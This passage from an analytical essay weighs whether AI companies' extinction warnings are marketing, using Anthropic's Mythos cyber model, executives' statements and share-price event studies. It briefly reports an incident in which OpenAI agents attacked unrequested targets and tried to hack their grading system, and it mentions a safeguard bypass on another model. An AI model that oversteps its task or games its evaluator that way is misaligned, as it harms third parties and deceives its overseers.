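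Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The sceptic didn't doubt all of the results, but complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that it wasn't clear what part people had played in finding the flaws. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), published three days after the launch, makes the same complaint about an older model, GPT-4. OpenAI's system card, a document describing the model's training and failures, recounted one of the model's alarming exploits but left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved. Quanta Magazine points out that companies publish these cards voluntarily, and suggests that companies make a product sound frightening because this is "the best advertising money can't buy".

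Daniel Stenberg was better placed to judge than most, because he leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called the launch an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". Mythos had reported five security flaws in curl, but his team confirmed only one, which was minor. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg was glad to have the report, but he saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws any better than earlier tools, and concluded that the hype "was primarily marketing".

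### Finding flaws and exploiting them

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* identifies the main disagreement as whether Mythos was much better than existing models. If older models could do most of the same things, keeping this one private would protect nobody. The answer for finding flaws differs from the answer for exploiting them (working out how to use them to attack a system).

The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws is mixed. Schneier reported that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper, public models. A commenter on his post objected that, as they understood it, Aisle had told those models exactly where to look, which makes the task much easier. Mozilla's results support Anthropic's claim. While testing Mythos, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148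 with Anthropic's previous best model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organizations rose in May to 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic's free credits had also paid for a lot of searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

Curl was an unusually hard test because its developers had already searched it with several AI tools. Stenberg's result is good evidence that those earlier tools were effective, but little evidence of what Mythos would find in ordinary software. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was about as good at finding flaws as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models had already been very good. Mythos's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered, both of which save people time.

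Anthropic's claim about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws holds up well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend for earlier models, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because several comparisons used an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

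Much of this lead came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one of them and supported the development of two others. The results of the fourth are especially valuable because it belongs to the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

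The institute also said that a real attack would be harder, because nobody defended its simulated network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Friedman's fear that criminals could hack any major infrastructure system went far beyond these findings.

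### Six months later

In May Anthropic reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in its partners' software. In a separate search of open-source projects, the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious, and reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real but only 62.4 per cent to be both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

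In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, and that there was "something fishy" about the data. He objected to the company withholding the details and asking people to trust it. About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public records. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings in open-source software, of which developers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Among the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

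The tiny number of repairs is weaker evidence against Mythos than it appears. Anthropic had reported fewer than a tenth of the findings to anyone who could fix them, because people had to check each one first. The delay shows how slowly people can repair software, but not whether the remaining findings are accurate. The gap in the severity ratings is stronger evidence against Mythos, since Anthropic had emphasized how serious the flaws were.

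Few of the flaws led to attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Attackers had used one of the 126 published vulnerabilities that came from Project Glasswing. Recorded Future (2026) found that most attackers who used AI in the first half of the year were adding it to their existing methods. These figures are evidence against the more extreme predictions made in April, but they don't show whether Anthropic was right to keep Mythos private. Anthropic had given the model to defenders, so the number of attacks could be low because the precaution worked or because the danger was overstated.

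A better test would be what happened once similar models became widely available. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public without a disaster, although it was weaker than Mythos at exploiting flaws. In October several groups using GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could use them to take control of any computer running a vulnerable site. In *The Hackening*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who compared the moment to 1 March 2020, just before the pandemic lockdowns. Nobody had reported mass attacks by 26 October. But Anthropic had been right that rivals would soon have models able to find dangerous flaws in essential software. Once they did, Anthropic could do little to prevent misuse by restricting its own model.

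*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that experts consulted in September thought established security practices and policies could largely control such risks. This is compatible with what Anthropic said in April. The purpose of Project Glasswing was to repair more software before attackers reach it, which is an established security practice.

### What Anthropic gained and gave up

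Anthropic certainly got publicity, though nobody has estimated its monetary value. An Insurance Journal article that was sceptical about the danger says the response increased "both the perceived threat and the company's stature". Even government departments were competing for access, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

The cost to Anthropic is also hard to calculate. It gave up two months of public sales before releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, in June. The $100 million in credits was a maximum, and free use costs a company less to provide than its listed price. Partners who used up their credits could keep using Mythos at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, so Project Glasswing also served as a free trial for some of the world's richest companies. The model needed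 so much computing that few organizations could have made full use of it anyway. Anthropic gave up more than OpenAI had with GPT-2, but a cynical company might have accepted the same bargain. Its decision in November to delay training its next model is a different kind of sacrifice.

Days after the June release, safety concerns forced Anthropic to give up sales. Masnick and Gellis (2026) report on Techdirt that the Trump administration placed export controls on Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after someone found a way around the safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. Anthropic shut off access to both models. The interruption was temporary, and newer versions of Fable were on public sale by November, but the episode shows that a reputation for danger can bring restrictions as well as customers. In Techdirt's view, the original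 launch probably fell "somewhere in between" extraordinary marketing and appropriate caution.

Neither launch shows why the company acted. A company that feared what its model could do would restrict it and explain the danger, but so would one that wanted attention and could afford to delay sales. Mythos really was better at exploiting flaws, so "criti-hype" is the wrong word for that part of the story, though its developer may still have wanted publicity. OpenAI's overestimate of GPT-2 could have been an honest mistake.

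Apart from internal messages, the most informative evidence would be a model that a company held back without telling anyone, because the company would have given up sales and gained no publicity. But outsiders rarely hear about such models, so most of the cases they can study are ones that companies chose to announce.

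## Who gives the warnings, and when

If extinction warnings are marketing, we would expect most AI companies to give them, especially when they are raising money. We can test this against executives' long record of public statements, whereas one essay by Amodei was too small a sample.

### Which companies warn

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely published a collection of statements about the danger from AI by the leaders of the biggest technology companies. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and all nine had outperformed the S&P 500 since ChatGPT's release. Among their current leaders, Lovely found only Elon Musk saying outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had said so too, but Altman and Amodei ran much smaller companies and Hassabis ran a division of Google.

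Satya Nadella of Microsoft told CBS in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and that people should stay unquestionably in charge. Four months later he told WIRED he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, even quickly, because it might do for the whole world what the industrial revolution had done for the West. His chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". By 2024 he was more careful and said only that nothing the industry would work on in the next year came close to that kind of risk.

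Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. His successor, Andy Jassy, praised generative AI to shareholders in 2024 without mentioning extinction. Tim Cook of Apple asked for regulation but avoided the question of extinction. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning when he told CBS that humanity might one day lose control of the technology.

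Lovely chose these quotations himself, and he was arguing against the idea that the technology industry had invented the fear. But a critic would struggle to find quotations in which Bezos and Zuckerberg warn of extinction. In 2014 Zuckerberg even invited Musk to his home, along with Yann LeCun and two other colleagues from Facebook, to talk him out of his fears. The journalist Cade Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI, so he evidently saw the warnings as bad for business.

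Huang's dismissals became blunter in 2026. In August he said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). By September he was telling CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, and that such predictions were irresponsible and had no basis in science (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He also said the people making them must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Days later he told a Salesforce conference that the predictions "are hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang has a motive for dismissing the warnings too, since a slower AI race would probably mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips.

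Nvidia, Apple and Amazon earn most of their money from chips, phones, shopping and cloud computing, so it is fairer to compare OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, which also train large models but don't advertise them with talk of extinction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, unlike the other three, grew out of the circle of people who already feared superintelligence, which suggests the warnings come from what the founders believed. The difference could also be commercial, because Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek became known for models that anyone could download, and it would be hard for a company to justify giving away a technology it called a threat to the species.

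### Altman and Amodei over time

Altman warned of extinction in February 2015, before he had an AI company. That June he said AI would most likely end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". He left extinction out of his Senate testimony that May and signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

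Altman's statements then became more optimistic. In November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board removed him, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" and predicted the best world ever. That month he also told a panel in San Francisco that current models didn't need heavy regulation, and that the next couple of generations probably wouldn't either. His essay "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, discussed only one specific harm, disruption to jobs. In December he said AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". When a Fox News interviewer asked what would happen if AI decided to take over, he answered that society already copes with institutions far more capable than any one person.

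Lovely thinks Altman probably believed his early warnings, and that investors, lawyers and regulators later gave company leaders reasons to sound calmer. A cynic could say that Altman talked about doom while OpenAI depended on donors who feared it, and stopped once Microsoft was funding the company. Both explanations fit the dates, but neither fits the idea that fear sells the product, because Altman had far more to sell in 2024 than in 2015 and talked about extinction far less.

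Amodei also worried about AI's risks before he had a company, and was working on them by 2016. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10 to 25 per cent, including from misuse and war as well as from machines out of control. A year later he published a hopeful essay, "Machines of Loving Grace". When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, he said he had never liked the term, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

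Amodei returned to the dangers in January 2026 with "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei complained that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 had often sounded like religion or science fiction, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, but he wrote that the world was now "considerably closer to real danger". Quartz thought the essay was partly "a positioning statement" for his company. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who is so slow that he takes a whole day to say hello.

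On 12 September 2026 Amodei reversed his position on slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that since about that summer AI has been helping to build its own successors, which has made progress drastically faster. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that developers in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement.

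He defended his earlier opposition by saying that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could barely act or deceive. Studying their alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explanation is reasonable, and the incident was real. But the essay also appeared four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation posts, when Anthropic badly needed a response to them. Anthropic also committed itself to less than the essay's title suggests. It agreed only to admit the evaluators, and Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

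Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, reports that Altman and Musk quickly backed the call and that Hassabis did so more cautiously. Garfinkle reports that Altman also ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, citing safety concerns. A company can have many reasons for postponing a share sale, and citing safety makes it look good. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but observed that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

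| Date | Statement | Money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Altman: "lights out for all of us" | Microsoft announces a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
| October 2023 | Amodei: 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe | Amazon and Google commit $6 billion to Anthropic during the year |
| September 2024 | Altman publishes "The Intelligence Age" | OpenAI closes a $6.6 billion funding round nine days later |
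| October 2024 | Amodei publishes "Machines of Loving Grace" | Anthropic is raising funds |
| January 2026 | Amodei publishes "The Adolescence of Technology" | Anthropic announces a $30 billion round in February |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slowdown | Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public |
| September 2026 | Altman backs the call | OpenAI rules out a share sale in 2026 |

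These dates can't settle whether executives frighten people when they want money, because the companies raise money so often that almost anything their leaders say will fall close to a deal. A critic could cite the rows for January 2023, October 2023 and January 2026 as proof that they do, and a defender could cite the two rows from 2024 as proof that they do the opposite. A proper test would also need periods without deals for comparison.

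### Close reading of the two hopeful essays

Emilio Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares "The Intelligence Age" with "Machines of Loving Grace". His title refers to the "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from the sociology of science for a shared vision of a good future that technology will bring, which institutions promote in public until it seems natural. Scholars first used it about governments. Barkett applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't answer to voters, and finds that both essays make the same four moves:

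1. The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei says he is often "turned off" by AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict the end of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
2. He presents AGI as the next stage of history, so nobody seems to have chosen it. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of disputed and expensive research as "deep learning worked".
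3. He admits a risk and absorbs it into the optimism. Altman concedes that this "will not be an entirely positive story", and finishes the sentence by saying that the upside is tremendous.
4. He makes his company seem indispensable without presenting it as a business. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett says that Amodei's first move is "not evidence of bad faith". He argues that rivals with such different styles would have written more different essays if each were only following a publicity plan, so something about their shared position must push them towards the same kind of essay. He allows that imitation and common market pressures may explain part of the likeness. His sample is small, with only two essays and no comparable company that wrote differently. He also doesn't study readers, so he can't say whether the essays persuaded anyone.

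Barkett is a little unfair to Amodei on the first move, because he seems to see even Amodei's criticism of prophets as adding to his authority. But Barkett does offer a way to test the move, by checking whether the modest opening narrows any of the claims that follow. The opening of "Machines of Loving Grace" doesn't narrow any of them.

The essays are relevant to the claim about motive because they promote AI by appealing to hope. In his essay, Amodei says he had mostly avoided discussing AI's benefits, partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists" or seem to be distracting people from the downsides. He assumed readers would suspect that praise of AI was marketing, whereas critics of doom hype suspect that warnings are.

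Barkett's fourth move supports the legitimation claim better than the claim about profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) openly makes the case for Anthropic's existence that the earlier essay left implicit. He still begins with cures for disease. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei always feels obliged to start with AI's great potential, and says Amodei asserts a good outcome more than he argues for it.

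### People with less to gain

A sacrifice can show that a person is sincere, but only within limits. Suppose it costs c and brings a reputation worth r to anyone who makes it, honest or not. Someone who really fears AI also values the safety it buys, s. A person who is pretending will make the sacrifice only if r is greater than c, while a frightened person will make it if r + s is greater than c. So the sacrifice tells them apart only when

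r < c < r + s

If it costs less than r, both will make it. If it costs more than r + s, neither will.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer. He was 75 and already well off, so losing the salary was probably not a great hardship. Saying that part of him regretted his life's work must have been harder. He gained a large audience, but he was already one of the most famous people in his field. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no job at a large technology company to give up. He turned away from the research that made him famous to work on AI safety, and he now leads LawZero, a nonprofit that depends on donors who share his concern. This gives him some interest in the alarm continuing, but neither he nor Hinton needs people to buy OpenAI's or Anthropic's products.

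Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to promise silence about OpenAI is stronger evidence, because he risked about $2 million in shares and declining to sign a private document brings no publicity in itself. OpenAI dropped the threat to departing employees' shares after the agreements became public, but this doesn't weaken the evidence, since he couldn't have counted on it when he refused. He has gained since then, as the best-known author of *AI 2027* and the head of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

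Jacob Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Nobody has published the value of those shares, but he would have received them just before a very large share sale. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry altogether.

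He wasn't entirely disinterested, because he still owned shares in OpenAI. He could have gained if his warnings made AI companies more attractive to investors, and lost if they led to a ban. He also became famous. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and television interviews followed. But his warnings were poor advertising for either company, since he accused both of acting irresponsibly. He did tell Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety so far, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would make it do.

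Coxon also wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. An employee of one of the companies had told Lovely much the same about a year before his survey, after discussing the subject with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings". If the warnings were a sales pitch, private estimates of the risk should be lower than public ones, but both witnesses say the fear continues in private, and Coxon says it is stronger there. Their accounts are second-hand and one of them is anonymous, so they are weaker evidence than internal messages would be.

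Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up nothing immediately, but he risked annoying his employer weeks before it filed to sell shares, and he risked his own money if he owns any. His statement may have helped Anthropic by showing that its staff can speak freely. But a company that sells itself mainly on being trustworthy with dangerous technology is unlikely to choose to announce that it has no plan for controlling it.

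### A six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the delay, ahead of Amodei's plans for legislation. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

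The AI Futures Project's model, reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while continuing the rest of its research. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four.

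Lifland and his colleagues want AI research to pause as soon as possible, so they were likely to find six weeks too short. But they praise the 14-day wait, and their estimate of the training delay comes from the same model.

A delay can do little for public safety and still lose the company money. Anthropic's next product may arrive later, and customers may go elsewhere. But if the delay barely slows the company's research, its rivals gain little ground and the loss looks modest too. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asks whether the pause might be "safety-washing", since perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another reader replies that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. A third points out that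 Anthropic is also moving researchers from improving its models to making them safe, which could set it back more than the delay does.

Amodei himself says that a good reputation helps a company. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then become interested in the same practice. Customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way, and he calls these effects "very strong". This may be a reason to hope that companies will compete on safety, as he suggests. It also means that r is large for Anthropic. If a company gains more from the reputation than it loses by the delay, it would make the same announcement even if it had no fear.

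The size of s matters too. If Amodei shared Lifland's view that a six-week delay gains only two or three days, r and r + s would be almost equal, and we could learn almost nothing about him from the delay. He probably values it more than that, because he expects to use the time to secure the weights. Even so, the delay is weak evidence of sincerity, much weaker than Kokotajlo's refusal. Anthropic had also completed its share sale on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, so the news couldn't lower the price it received. Postponing the sale, as Karpf suggested in September, would have been harder to explain as publicity.

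### Sincere people and different sales pitches

Many critics no longer dispute that the people giving the warnings mean them. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against people who called him a Democratic operative, and treats Hubinger's post as evidence of what AI companies' staff really think. But he believes a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful. He writes that investors put in billions more every time doomers "scream that AI is going to kill us all", but gives no figures for this.

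Employees who sincerely worry about AI's dangers can be very useful to a company. They will put up with long hours if they think the future depends on their work, and their visible concern about safety makes outsiders trust the firm more. Coxon described to Mills what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people inside Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Stanciuc calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the danger but thinks they can't stop alone. Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, explains Amodei's call for a slowdown as self-deception, in which Amodei sincerely holds a belief that suits his company.

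Critics also reply that different messages help different firms. On this view, Huang says there is nothing to fear because Nvidia sells chips to everyone and wants as many data centres as possible. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, which works only if people think AI is dangerous. This is plausible, and it refutes the argument that Meta's or Amazon's silence proves the warnings sincere. But a critic who uses it can no longer simply claim that warnings of doom help sell AI, and has to predict which companies will give them and when they will stop.

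Altman is the hardest case for such a theory. He ran the same company throughout, but his public message went from warnings of extinction to talk of the best world ever, and then to support for a slowdown. A critic can match each change to what OpenAI needed at the time. But Altman's beliefs could also have changed as the technology did, and his public statements alone aren't enough to tell whether his beliefs or OpenAI's needs changed first.

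## How investors respond

Critics can fit Altman's and Amodei's changing statements to almost any theory of their motives. Investors are easier to study because every purchase has a date and a price. According to the investment claim, extinction warnings bring in money by making AI sound powerful. If so, shares in AI companies and their suppliers should do better than the rest of the market after a prominent warning. Companies selling AI shares should also want buyers to think about extinction. Events in the autumn of 2026 allow a rough check of both predictions.

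### Measuring the effect of news

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They can't simply look at what the share did that day, because most shares rise and fall together. So they first look at an earlier period, often several months long, and work out how strongly the share usually responds to the market as a whole. This sensitivity is called beta. A share with a beta of 1.5 typically rises or falls 1.5 per cent when the market moves 1 per cent. They then calculate:

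expected move = beta × the market's move

excess move = actual move − expected move

(Full studies also add the share's average daily drift to the expected move, but this is close to zero over a single day.) Finally, researchers compare the excess move with the usual gap between the share's actual and expected moves on ordinary days, because a small excess in a volatile share is not evidence of an effect.

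The method works best when the news surprises investors, its timing is known exactly and nothing else important happens around the same time. Extinction warnings seldom meet these conditions. Investors have heard them since at least 2023, so share prices may already reflect them.

In September 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public, so neither had a daily share price. Investors could react only by buying or selling related shares, such as those of Nvidia and Micron, which make chips for AI. Nvidia doesn't warn of extinction, and its chief executive ridicules the idea, but it would sell more chips if warnings attracted money to its customers.

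### The days after Coxon's post

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". Critics of doom hype would expect this kind of statement to impress investors. His warning was the main news about AI for three trading days, until Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September.

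| Trading day | AI news | Nasdaq at close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 September | Coxon posts his warning | 26,421 | −0.3% |
| Wednesday 9 September | First full day of trading after the post | 26,253 | −0.6% |
| Thursday 10 September | Argument over the post continues | 26,082 | −0.7% |
| Friday 11 September | Argument over the post continues | 26,333 | +1.0% |
| Monday 14 September | First day of trading after Amodei's call for a slowdown | 26,186 | −0.6% |

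The Nasdaq, an index weighted heavily toward technology companies, fell on the two days after Coxon's post, but so did the broader market. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Brent oil tops 100 dollars* (2026) attributes Wednesday's fall to the price of oil, which jumped after the United States struck five Iranian tankers. Higher oil prices made investors expect more inflation and higher interest rates. Ten of the 11 sectors in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost value, and industrial companies fell the most. The index's run of losses began before Coxon's post. On Thursday oil rose again, and the S&P 500 had its fourth loss in a row, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026).

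Technology shares fell about as much as expected on Wednesday and Thursday, assuming that the Nasdaq normally moves 1.2 times as far as the S&P 500. The S&P 500 fell 0.48 per cent on Wednesday, which implies a fall of 0.58 per cent in the Nasdaq, and the Nasdaq fell 0.64 per cent. On Thursday the implied fall was 0.70 per cent and the actual fall was 0.65 per cent. From the start of that week to Thursday's close, the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 each lost 1.6 per cent. The Dow Jones index, which covers 30 large companies, lost 2.5 per cent, and the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, lost 2.8 per cent. On Friday the Nasdaq recovered most of its losses and finished a third of 1 per cent below its close on the day of the post.

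Coxon's posts had a huge audience, yet technology shares as a group barely moved. This counts against the idea that a frightening description of AI makes investors rush to buy or sell. But an index could hide opposite movements in individual companies. Coxon was also an unusual messenger, since he was leaving the industry and accused his former employers of recklessness. Investors might react differently to an executive who gives the same warning and presents their own company as the solution.

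### The fall on 14 September

Amodei is such an executive, and his essay calling for a slowdown appeared on a Saturday. Markets were closed until Monday, so investors had time to read it.

CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 0.6 per cent that day and the S&P 500 fell 0.5 per cent, while Nvidia lost 3.4 per cent and Micron 5.3 per cent. Assuming a beta of 1.5, Nvidia's expected fall, given the drop in the S&P 500, was 0.75 per cent, so it fell 2.65 percentage points more than expected. That excess would be 2.9 points with a beta of 1 and 2.4 with a beta of 2, so the choice of beta makes little difference. Micron's excess fall, also assuming a beta of 1.5, was 4.55 points.

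The calculation probably understates Nvidia's fall, because Nvidia is a large part of the index. If it made up 8 per cent of the S&P 500, its loss would account for 0.27 percentage points of the index's 0.5 per cent loss, and the other companies would hardly have fallen. Technology shares in general did not move unusually either. If the Nasdaq moves 1.2 times as far as the S&P 500, it should have fallen 0.6 per cent, and it did. Adam Crisafulli, who runs the advisory firm Vital Knowledge, told CBS News that the worst early losses were among "pick and shovel" companies, which supply the AI industry with equipment.

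The call for a slowdown may plausibly have hurt chipmakers, and the timing and pattern of the falls fit that explanation, but a single day is weak evidence. If Nvidia's shares normally stray from their expected move by about 2 percentage points a day, chance alone would produce an excess fall of at least 2.65 points on about one day in eleven. Micron's fall makes chance a less likely explanation, but not by much, because the two companies sell to the same customers and their shares often move together.

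### Fear of extinction or fear of lost sales

CBS News attributed the sell-off to investors' worry that spending on AI might not last. Reporters have to explain market falls the same day, often without knowing who sold or why, but this explanation makes sense. If AI developers slow down, they will need fewer chips, and an investor can reach that conclusion without believing that AI will ever hurt anyone.

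Fear of extinction explains the pattern less well. An investor who expected everyone to die would have no reason to move money from Nvidia into a supermarket chain, because the supermarket's shares would be worthless too. Fear of extinction should therefore have little effect on relative share prices. It could affect chipmakers indirectly, if investors expected frightened voters to demand a ban on advanced AI. But a ban would reduce Nvidia's sales, so its shares would fall just as they would if investors were worried only about spending.

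Amodei also reported that AI was speeding up its own development, which may have led some investors to buy chip shares while others sold because of the proposed slowdown. The price change reflects only the net effect, so one episode isn't enough to measure the two influences separately.

A loss for Nvidia is not necessarily a loss for Anthropic, which buys computing power and might welcome weaker demand for chips if that made them cheaper. The fall on 14 September counts against the claim that all alarm is good for the whole AI industry, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that alarm is good for the companies that raise it.

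Shares fell again on Tuesday, but dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Move Mostly Lower On Higher Treasury Yields, Crude Oil Prices* (2026) attributes this to higher Treasury yields and oil prices. On Wednesday the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates, and the Dow fell 631 points (Dittman, *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates*, 2026). That was more than 1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent on the day after Amodei's weekend essay. In early October the S&P 500 reached a record high, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). The warnings and the call for a slowdown therefore didn't start a lasting decline in share prices, whatever effect they had in September.

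A convincing study would need many warnings. If a typical warning moves a share by 0.5 percentage points and the share's ordinary daily scatter is 2 points, the number required is about

(2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 125

The 2.8 comes from the conventional standards of a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The study would also need all 125 warnings to fall on separate days, with no product launch or funding announcement alongside them. Even then, it would miss any influence too gradual to show up on a single day. For example, a decade of talk about superintelligence might have slowly persuaded investors that AI would be enormously important.

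### Anthropic's S-1

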